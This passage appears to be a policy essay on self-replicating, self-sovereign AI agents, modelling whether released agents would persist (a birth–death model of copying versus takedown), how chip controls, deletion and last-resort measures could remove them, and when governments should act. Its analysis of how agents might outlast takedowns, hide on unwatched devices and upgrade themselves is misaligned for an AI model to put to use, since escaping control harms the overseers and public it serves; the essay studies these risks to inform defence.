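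This seems fairly to describe somebody who releases agents in the sincere belief that computation can never be unsafe. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be more reluctant to act when more others could. In one version of the model, a person should go ahead only if his own estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. A simpler rule is to imagine a vote among everyone who could act and follow the majority. This is cheap and needs no chip registry, but it restrains only people who care about the common good.

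The same mathematics applies to a plan that needs everybody to take part. If 190 states each had an independent 99 per cent chance of joining a treaty on computing power, the chance that all would join would be only 15 per cent. Worldwide control is therefore vulnerable both to one person who releases an agent and to one state that won't join.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War and would presumably have lost a vote among his colleagues. Such cases are a good objection to a general rule against acting alone, but a weaker one where mistakes are hard to undo, as they might be with agents that copy themselves.

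### How much harm one success could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to govern together, and people's motives vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

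Two of Bostrom's thought experiments show how the number of successes needed for devastation depends on the harm each one does. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person would probably destroy only one city, so devastation requires hundreds of people to use such bombs, and Bostrom expects that hundreds would. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people need a year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, so one success is enough. If the bombs also took five people a year to make, he thinks most cities would probably escape destruction.

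The publicly known agents of 2026 do far less damage than any of these. One per cent of the world's AI chips in May could have run about 62,500 agents on Kimi K3. If each stole the roughly $56,000 a year it needed for its share of a cluster, they would steal $3.5 billion a year in total. Sourbut estimates that cybercriminals, viruses and similar threats already do trillions of dollars of damage a year, and calls this largely manageable. Victims often lose more than thieves gain, but their losses would have to be hundreds of times what the agents stole to reach that figure.

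That calculation assumes each agent can do no more harm than a petty thief. A single agent that could design a pathogen and get somebody to make it would be much closer to bio-doom, and limiting the number of agents would then give little protection.

### From one copy to a population

Breaches may be likely, but a population of agents also has to survive its first few weeks if it is to last. Hyperdimensional compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to introducing a new species into an ecosystem. The first British settlers took rabbits to Australia in 1788, but Bostrom and colleagues write that there were still virtually none in the wild by the mid-1800s. Then in 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, and they multiplied until they overran large areas of farmland.

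Copying faster than takedown, the condition that Qu and colleagues set for persistence, doesn't guarantee survival. A simple birth–death model, which biologists use for small populations, shows why. Suppose every running copy starts new copies at an average rate $\lambda$ and that people stop it at an average rate $\mu$. The next thing to happen to a lone copy is a takedown with probability $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$, or a successful copying with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. After a copying there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out for the population to disappear. If $q$ is the probability that the line from one copy eventually dies out, then

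$$q = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,q^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, $q = 1$ and $q = \mu/\lambda$. If copying is no faster than takedown, extinction is certain. If copying is faster, the line from one copy dies out with probability $\mu/\lambda$, and a population that starts with $n$ copies dies out with probability

$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\right)^n.$$

| Copying rate ÷ takedown rate | One copy dies out | Ten copies die out | A hundred copies die out |
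|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 16% | Almost never |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost never |

The argument's fourth premise, that one agent is enough to establish a lasting presence, is therefore usually false when copying is only slightly faster than takedown. At 1.2 times the takedown rate, five out of six lines die out. But a release may involve many copies, and Hyperdimensional describes meeting people who talk of releasing swarms. Repeated attempts also help the agents, since ten separate releases of one copy are equivalent in this model to one release of ten.

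The two models can be combined. If 100 independent actors each have a 1 per cent chance of success, a breach is 63 per cent likely. If each successful actor releases one copy and copying is 1.2 times as fast as takedown, the chance of at least one lasting population is about 15 per cent. If each releases ten copies, it is 57 per cent. If copying is no faster than takedown, the chance is zero. If, purely for illustration, one lasting population in a hundred caused a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.2 per cent with single copies and 0.8 per cent with ten. Treating the chance of a breach as the chance of a catastrophe could easily overstate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

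Real copying rates are mostly unknown. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic, suggest that small models may soon be able to spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes, with a doubling time of days. If such a population doubled every three days when nobody interfered, each copy would make about 0.23 new ones a day, and defenders would have to stop the average copy within 4.3 days to make the population shrink. If it doubled every three weeks, they would have 30 days. A cloud company that monitors its servers might meet either deadline, but most people never check what their TV box is running.

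### How leaky controls change both rates

A control that misses many chips can still stop a population of agents from lasting, by slowing copying, speeding up takedowns or both. Suppose an agent earns $1,200 a week, spends $1,000 of it on computing power and saves the other $200. If a new copy costs $2,000 to set up, the agent can make one every ten weeks. If defenders stop the average copy after twelve weeks, copying is 1.2 times as fast as takedown, and a population can last.

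If tighter controls make untracked chips scarcer and raise the rent by 10 per cent, the agent saves only $100 a week and needs twenty weeks to save for each new copy. The average copy then makes only 0.6 new ones before somebody stops it, so the line dies out even though the controls never prevented the agent from renting chips. At the old rent, stopping the average copy after ten weeks instead of twelve would also have been enough.

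A small rise in rent has a large effect here because the agent was barely profitable. An agent that earned $3,000 a week would save $1,900 instead of $2,000 and would still make a copy about every week. One that stole its computing power would pay no rent. Leaky controls could therefore eliminate many barely profitable agents while hardly affecting the most successful ones, which are probably the most dangerous.

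Qu and colleagues suggest several measures of this kind. Companies could watch for unusual patterns in how software rents servers, which should speed up takedowns. They could also add costs to fully automated transactions, or require a human at sensitive steps, which would slow copying. An agent might avoid suspicion by renting servers more slowly, but then it would also copy itself more slowly.

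Average rates can mislead, however, if some machines are much safer for agents than others. Suppose cloud companies delete most new copies within hours, but 1 per cent of attempts reach a machine whose owner leaves the copy alone for two years. At one attempt a week, a copy on such a machine will make 104 attempts in that time. On average, 1.04 of them will reach another safe machine, which is just enough for a lasting population. If safe machines were half as common, the figure would be 0.52 and the population would die out. The result therefore depends as much on how long agents survive on the machines a control misses as on the share of machines it reaches.

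### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that defenders stop each copy independently of the others, but copies of one agent share an AI model, a design and perhaps a wallet. A single security update or frozen account might stop most of them in a day. Where that is possible, the formula understates the chance that all the copies die out.

It also keeps the rates of copying and takedown fixed, but defenders would learn to recognise an agent that had been spreading for months, and a Level 4 agent would change its methods in response. It is hard to say which side would learn faster. Even if defenders at first removed copies faster than the agent made them, the agent could survive if it improved before its last copy disappeared.

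Untracked chips can run only a limited number of agents, so growth is limited too. As the machines filled up, copying would slow until it matched the rate of takedowns. Any population with a maximum size must eventually die out by chance, but a large one could take so long that this makes no practical difference.

Finally, people can keep releasing agents. Suppose defenders stop each copy after twelve weeks, and it makes 0.9 new copies on average before then. Each release of one copy then leads to an average of ten copies, including the original, before the line dies out. If people release ten such agents a year, about 23 copies will be running at a typical moment. Some copies would almost always be running, so for anyone living with the agents, this would look much like a small lasting population.

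### Prevalence, existence and rarity

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies, platforms or governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. They say that agents can spread across providers and countries, and that a cryptocurrency wallet makes them less dependent on any one sponsor. If "existence" means that at least one agent gets past the controls, they are almost certainly right, because any control would miss many small machines.

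If it means a lasting population, though, the claim doesn't follow from their own condition. Spreading across countries helps an agent avoid takedowns, and money helps it pay for copies, but neither guarantees that copying will be faster than takedown. A control that makes copying slower than takedown can prevent a lasting population, as in the example of the 10 per cent rise in rent.

Reducing the number of autonomous agents may still help a great deal. If each agent does about the same amount of harm, halving their number halves the harm. Controls that only reduce the number of agents are inadequate mainly for people who think a single agent could do all the harm.

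Some might object that such agents will be too rare to matter. Hyperdimensional says that agents working alone may not be very profitable, which would keep their numbers comparatively low. Qu and colleagues argue that even rare systems can have a disproportionate effect if they are hard to shut down, pay for themselves and can copy themselves. They give early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains as examples of fringe technologies that had lasting effects.

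These examples support only part of the reply. Botnets and blockchains mattered once they had spread to many computers, so they show that something rare may not stay rare, but not that a few agents would matter while they were still few. That depends on what each agent can do and what it can reach. For example, one agent inside an electricity company's network could do more harm than ten thousand agents selling newsletters.

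### The case for one superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a single superintelligence, built anywhere with methods like today's, would be enough to cause human extinction. They reason that developers can't choose exactly what an AI system will pursue, because they train it rather than design it piece by piece. In their view, a superintelligence would probably pursue something other than human welfare. It would have a use for the resources people need to live, and it would be so much better than humans at planning and invention that people could not stop it.

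In terms of the birth–death model, a superintelligence would copy itself so quickly, or hide so well, that the chance of its line dying out would be close to zero. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't really depend on the model, because they would expect a superintelligence to win even if it started on its developer's own machines, under the developer's nominal control. The "one success" in their argument is the creation of the system, which may come before any breach.

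This changes who the $N$ actors are. If a superintelligence requires an enormous training run, only a few companies and governments could build one, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding the data centres. Ten developers with a 1 per cent chance each would give a total chance of about 10 per cent. The millions of people who own gaming cards would matter only if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed for training. So Yudkowsky and Soares' view strongly supports limits on training, but gives much less support to a search for every small machine that runs an existing model.

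Critics can accept that a system as capable as Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be unstoppable, and still doubt that developers will build one soon or that its aims would be so hostile to human life. They can also doubt that intelligence would be enough, since even a brilliant plan may need factories, laboratory work and human cooperation, which take time and might give people a chance to notice. The weak agents of 2026 don't settle these questions, because Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a far more capable system.

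The positions differ mainly in what they assume an agent can do:

| Position | Ability it assumes | Successes needed for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Rare agents hardly matter | Agents cover their costs at best | A very large number, if it is possible at all |
| Hyperdimensional | Agents support themselves and work in swarms, and will soon be smarter than humans | Unclear, and dependent on laws and institutions |
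| Qu and colleagues | Agents earn money, copy themselves and adapt | Unclear, though a few could have a considerable effect |
| "Easy nukes", applied to agents | Each agent can destroy about one city | Hundreds |
| "Bio-doom", applied to agents | One agent can kill billions | One |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One system can outthink all of humanity | One, possibly without a breach |

An agent's abilities may also change after its release. A population established on Kimi K3.1 Pro could download a better open-weight model when somebody published one, if the model fitted on the available chips. It would not have to train anything or get past the controls a second time, so a harmless population could become a dangerous one. Defenders would get better models too, and probably sooner, because the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. A limit on training like Barnett's could prevent most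 of these upgrades, even if it never led to the capture of any agents.

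## Whether an agent that has spread could be removed

A limit on training might stop a population of agents from becoming more capable, but the agents would still be there. According to the fifth premise of the argument, nobody could then remove them. No law of physics makes this true. Every agent runs on chips that somebody could unplug, and people could in principle find all of those chips. "Cannot be removed" could mean any of four things:

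- Physically impossible: no amount of effort would undo it. This is true of any deaths an agent causes, but not of the agent itself.
- Too costly: people could do it, but only by giving up something they value more, such as the internet.
- Too slow: people could do it, but the agent would do its harm first.
- Impossible to verify: people may have done it, but they can't prove it to anyone else.

How much disruption a government would accept to remove an agent depends on the danger. A government would not shut down its power grid to get rid of an agent that sells newsletters, but it might do so to stop one that was killing thousands of people. Whether removal would be too slow depends partly on how well people have prepared. Even after a successful removal, it can be hard to verify that the agent is gone, which matters most between states that distrust each other.

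### Barnett's ratings

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; states lack the means to deter and punish violations |
| Difficult | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new ones; developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
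| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods make training limits obsolete; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases an autonomous model |

Most of the reversible items are decisions that can be changed, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors. Everything in the bottom row involves information, either a method or a file of weights, which people can copy faster than anyone can retrieve the copies.

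Barnett's rating for released weights depends on how widely they have spread. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model that fits on an unmonitored cluster, he thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop them from running it. If only a small group has the weights, the authorities might still step in, though it would be extremely hard to check that nobody in the group had passed on a copy.

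Barnett gives autonomous models the same rating because they might obtain new computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. His table applies this rating to all autonomous models, including weak ones that he accepts may do little harm, but in the text he writes only that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one "could prove extraordinarily difficult". A population that barely covers its costs should be much easier to remove, and in the birth–death model it might die out even if nobody intervened.

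The ratings are one author's judgements, and he gives no costs, probabilities or timescales for them. They are most convincing for published weights, where the reasoning is simple and there are already many examples, and least convincing for autonomous agents, because nobody has yet had to remove one that had spread.

### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

Suppose China agreed to delete a dangerous model and let American inspectors watch a company wipe every disk in its data centre. The inspectors would know that those disks were blank, but not whether another copy existed elsewhere. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

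Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training makes it harder, because developers run many copies of a model on different chips and save numerous checkpoints, or snapshots of the partly trained model. Even tamper-proof records of the whole process wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, according to Barnett, since somebody might extract the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry. The developer could do this much more easily than a thief. Surveillance that began after training might also be too late.

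Confirming that every copy of an agent has been deleted would be harder than confirming nuclear disarmament. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining enriched uranium with records of how much its plants had produced. A shortfall could have meant that some was hidden. Inspectors couldn't detect hidden copies of an agent this way, because copying a file of weights leaves the original intact.

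Random checks don't help much either, because nobody has a list of the copies of a file to sample from, as an inspector does with registered chips. If 1,000 people had downloaded a model and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them would delete it would be about 1 in 23,000.

States can at least check the chips. Barnett suggests that if nobody trusted the monitoring, governments could switch off their AI chips as a last resort and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would also stop the chips' useful work. A stored copy of an agent does nothing until someone runs it, so states that controlled enough of the world's chips could tolerate some uncertainty about who still had a copy. They could never be sure that the agent was gone for good, though, because anyone with a copy and an unmonitored machine could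 start it again.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A model whose weights only one company holds is far easier to withdraw. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company three days later to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

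Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the order public, so Anthropic is the main source for its contents.

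The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, objected that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). By 30 June Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That day the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and announced that exporting them no longer required a licence (post quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again the next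 day.

The government stopped public use of a leading model worldwide with one letter, and allowed it again with another less than three weeks later. The government needed no inspectors and no proof of deletion, because Anthropic had the only known copy and obeyed. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so this was a suspension rather than a removal. If somebody had stolen the weights before 12 June, the order would have cut off every paying customer without stopping the stolen copy. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, among other models, could reproduce the flaws, and the order didn't cover the Chinese company that makes it.

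Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quotes Aguirre on an agent that has moved from its developer's machines to a rented server. He says there is then "no one to turn you off", because the agent pays its own bill or the person paying doesn't know it is there. The rental company can still turn the agent off once it finds it. But if the agent has copies at a hundred companies, each company has to find and shut down the copies on its own servers, and nobody has a list of which companies those are.

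### RAND's study of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone in an extreme case. He assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens humanity on a large scale. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be a more sensible response to a smaller threat.

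The most drastic measure is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding reduces it tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded in this way. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, which would also hurt the people fighting the AI. Other nuclear states could mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

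Shutting down the internet would not kill anyone directly, but Vermeer expects it to cause massive economic harm, because finance, public safety and the control of water and power all rely on it. He also doubts that a shutdown would work, because the internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Many of the organisations involved are outside American control. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but it wouldn't remove any copies, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

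Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI instead. One would spread and use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't have it, and the other would find the rogue AI and delete it. He considers these more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, partly because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to take whatever machines it could find. But neither kind exists yet, and either might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, in which case its makers could lose control of it too.

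Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore very important. This is fair for his scenario, which is close to the worst imaginable. His analysis doesn't show that weaker agents would be hard to remove, only that these three measures would be far out of proportion to the threat from such agents. The 62,500 agents in the earlier example would steal $3.5 billion a year. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion a day, so an internet shutdown that cut output by only 2 per cent would cost about $6 billion a day, more than the agents would steal in a year.

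### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND also tested how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, beginning in the spring of 2025. About 50 people, including current and former officials and analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

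The players' biggest difficulty in the first half was deciding whom to blame. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, and the wrong choice could give the agents a week to spread. Some measures seemed worthwhile in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

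Many players thought the rogue agents had already spread so far that an effective response "might be nearly impossible", as Smith and colleagues put it. They asked for experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI within days, backup systems and a plan, and thought the government had none of these. Their pessimism is weak evidence about what agents could do, because the organisers had written the agents' success into the story. It is stronger evidence about the government, which in 2025 apparently had no plan for people in these jobs to follow.

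### Conficker, Emotet and smallpox

Attempts to remove other things that copy themselves have had mixed results. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer), began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm used, but millions of owners hadn't installed it. A group of companies and researchers worked out which web addresses the infected machines would contact for instructions, and took over or blocked those addresses. This largely prevented the worm's makers from using the machines, but it didn't remove the worm from them.

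In 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm, six years after the Conficker Working Group had cut it off from its makers and even though they had abandoned it. Some countries had set up centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found that these had no detectable effect. The group could cut the worm off because a few organisations could act for everyone, but removing it depended on millions of owners who had little reason to bother.

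An agent that needs 32 H100s could run in far fewer places than the Conficker worm did, and the owner of such a cluster would have good reason to remove it. A small agent that runs on a gaming card is more like Conficker. It might also be harder to remove, because it could gain new abilities without its makers and the worm could not.

Police had more success with Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to break into organisations. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries seized its servers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the previous ten months. Those computers took their instructions from the servers, so police used the servers to send them a program that uninstalled Emotet in April. But some of the people behind it were still free, and by November a new version was spreading.

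The operation worked because Emotet had a centre. A population of agents that shared a wallet or relied on a single model supplier would have one too. If each agent had its own money and its own copy of the model weights, investigators would have to find the agents one at a time. Emotet's return also shows why it matters to catch the people responsible, who can otherwise release it again.

Eradication succeeded against smallpox. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, when the disease infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus lived only in humans and caused a rash that anyone could recognise. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, rather than everybody, and this was enough to make the average case lead to less than one more. The United States and the Soviet Union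 both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

Unlike smallpox, an agent causes no rash that would reveal it, and a machine cleared of one agent can run another the next day. An agent could also read about the campaign against it. The smallpox campaign still shows that people can eliminate something without controlling every place where it might live, provided they can find cases quickly and governments cooperate. But this has been rare, and the only other disease people have eradicated is rinderpest, which affected cattle.

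Even smallpox still exists in two laboratories, one American and one Russian, that officially keep samples, and in 2014 staff found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room in Maryland. The disease hasn't come back, largely because so few people have the virus and those who do guard it carefully. By contrast, thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model, and some people want to release agents.

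### Starving agents of chips

Governments might not need to find every agent. If they tracked all new chips, agents could use only old ones, which eventually break. There would be fewer agents each year, while everyone else's computing power grew.

How long this would take depends on how long chips last. The big cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years for accounting purposes, but chips can remain useful for longer. In 2023, Microsoft was still renting out Nvidia's K80, a chip launched in 2014. The best public data on failures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times. That is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year, although many of the faults would not have been permanent.

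Suppose that agents had the use of 200,000 untracked H100s, or 1 per cent of the world's stock in May 2026. At ten agents per cluster of 32, the chips that survived could run this many:

| Years from now | If 9% of chips fail each year | If half fail every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 39,000 | 19,700 |
| 10 | 24,300 | 6,200 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 600 |

If half the chips failed every three years, it would take about 38 years until too few were left to form a single cluster, or about 93 years if 9 per cent failed each year. Real chips might wear out faster as they age, and spare parts would become scarce. But on these figures, a lack of new chips alone would greatly reduce the number of agents within a couple of decades and would take much longer to eliminate them.

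Better models could offset the loss of chips. By the earlier rough conversion, the size of a model with a given ability shrinks by a factor of at least 1.7 a year, while the number of chips would shrink by a factor of only about 1.26 a year if half were lost every three years. The surviving chips could then run about a third more agents of the same ability every year. This requires someone to keep publishing better small models, so a government that wanted to deprive agents of computing power would have to limit open-weight models as well as track chips. If it managed both, the remaining agents would have only old models while their pursuers used new ones.

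Agents might also rent new chips, which a register of owners wouldn't prevent, and small agents could run on new gaming cards. Preventing both would require identity checks on every cloud customer and a register of millions of home computers.

Cutting off new chips would work much better alongside an active search. If 9 per cent of the untracked chips failed each year and investigators seized 30 per cent of those that remained, it would take about 19 years to get below one cluster, instead of 93 without the search. The shortage might eliminate the agents sooner by making new copies so expensive that takedowns outpaced copying. However, the 19-year estimate assumes that investigators would keep finding the same share every year. They would probably find the careless agents first, so the last few clusters could take much longer to remove than estimated.

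## Whether to act early, wait or adapt

Removing agents that have spread could take decades, but nobody knows yet whether they will do serious harm. Governments therefore have to decide whether to pay for controls before knowing if the controls are needed. Economists began studying this kind of choice in the 1970s, starting with decisions about developing wild land.

### Option value

Suppose a landowner can earn 10 by building on a valley. If he leaves it wild, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth nothing or 16. Leaving it wild is therefore worth 8 on average, less than building now. If he waits until he knows the valley's value, he can still build if it is worth nothing and leave it alone if it is worth 16, which brings him 13 on average. Waiting is worth 3 more than building now because it lets him avoid destroying a valley worth 16, which he could never restore.

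*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea, and the French economist Claude Henry developed it the same year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, a choice that can't be undone, and a chance to learn more. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the landowner in the example cares only about average outcomes.

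Letting agents spread is like building on the valley, so the theory seems to favour controlling them early. But the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the environmental idea to a similar one about business investment, where irreversibility is a reason to delay spending. The theory's support for early control therefore depends on whether the agents or the controls would be harder to get rid of.

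### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls cost 5, that agents have a 20 per cent chance of proving dangerous, and that dangerous agents would do damage of 100 without controls. A government that acts now pays 5. A government that waits pays nothing if agents prove harmless. If they prove dangerous, it still has time to impose controls half the time, and otherwise suffers the full damage. On average, waiting costs

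$$0.2 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 5) = 10.5.$$

Acting is therefore cheaper. The two choices cost the same if the window for imposing controls closes 21 per cent of the time.

The case for acting now is weaker if controls work only half the time. Acting now then leads to a total loss of 15, made up of 5 for acting and average damage of 10, while waiting leads to a loss of 15.5. The break-even chance of the window closing rises to 44 per cent.

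More generally, let $p$ be the chance of danger, $D$ the damage, $K$ the cost of controls, $e$ the chance that they work and $w$ the chance that the window closes. Acting early is cheaper if

$$p\,w\,e\,D > K\,(1 - p(1-w)).$$

The left side is the damage that early controls would prevent and late ones would miss. The right side is the money that waiting saves on average. With the original numbers, the left side is 10 and the right side is 4.5, so acting early is cheaper. Waiting would be cheaper if the damage were less than 45 instead of 100. Someone who expects agents to commit petty theft and someone who expects them to design pathogens can therefore accept the same formula but disagree about what to do.

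Governments also have a cheaper choice than full controls, which is to prepare. Suppose that spending 1 now, perhaps on a chip register, reduces the chance of the window closing from 50 to 10 per cent. The government then waits and imposes controls only if it needs them:

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait | Prepare, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Controls work half the time | 15 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
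| Dangerous agents cost 10, not 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Preparation leaves a 30% chance of closing | 5 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

Preparing has the smallest expected loss in the first two rows. With the original numbers, it is better than acting at once if it reduces the chance of the window closing to below about 16 per cent.

### Points of no return that nobody can see

Barnett recommends something close to the last column. He argues that governments can't wait for a warning because they might learn where a point of no return was only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do once its developer trains it, or how to tell whether a system could develop dangerous successors by itself.

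Even a small annual risk adds up quickly. If the window has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, the chance that it has closed passes 21 per cent in the third year and 44 per cent in the sixth.

It may also already be too late for controls to work, without anyone having noticed. In the original example, acting now is still better unless the chance of this is above about 52 per cent, assuming that a government that waited would not then pay for useless controls. The chance is probably higher than that for weak agents that run on published models, but it seems much lower for far more capable models that nobody has trained yet.

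Barnett's first steps are meant to cost little now and do not include a halt to AI development. He proposes that governments locate existing chips, keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept later inspections, and fund research into monitoring. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their large data centres are.

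Some of this would help even a government that never imposed controls, because it would learn more about agents while it waited. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes similar ideas from other governments. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for independent testing, shared reports of serious incidents and talks on an international institution, but the American and Chinese leaders did not sign.

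Other steps on Barnett's list have bigger drawbacks than it may seem. He wants new chips to work only if their location is verified, which is a kind of off-switch. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track, but universities and small firms would depend more on the few companies that already own most of the world's AI computing power.

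His argument about invisible thresholds also needs a limit, because most new technologies might have some unseen point of no return, and the same reasoning would justify restricting nearly all of them. The argument is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, but for burdensome ones only if there is some independent reason to expect great harm.

### Controls that are hard to undo

Anyone who fears permanent surveillance can also use option value to argue against early controls. A global regime would create agencies, inspectors and licensing systems, and their staff and suppliers would have reasons to keep them. If agents then turned out to be harmless, the world might still be unable to use them freely.

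Suppose keeping unnecessary controls would add 20 in lost benefits. In the original example, acting now would then be worse than waiting if the controls were more than about 34 per cent likely to become permanent.

Recent American controls on AI have been easy to undo. One president revoked another's order on reporting large training runs, and the government withdrew its June restrictions on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks. But these were decisions by one government about its own companies. A treaty built on mutual inspection would be harder to relax, because each side might suspect the other of wanting to cheat.

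Still, people can end a control by deciding to, which isn't true of an agent that has spread. But those with the power to end the control may benefit from keeping it. Laws that expire unless legislators renew them would help, as would narrow rules. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to impose extra duties only where a model has serious hacking ability and somebody is foreseeably exposed to it. Regulators would review each model's rating after updates or safeguard failures.

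### Ball's case for adapting

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents were probably always inevitable. If he is right, governments in the example never had a chance to prevent them, so the average damage is 20 whenever governments act, and only measures that make the agents less harmful are worth paying for. If such measures cost 5 and halved the damage, the total of cost and damage would fall to 15.

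Ball would give every agent a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. If an agent worked for someone, everyone it dealt with could see that it belonged to a person who could be held responsible. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen.

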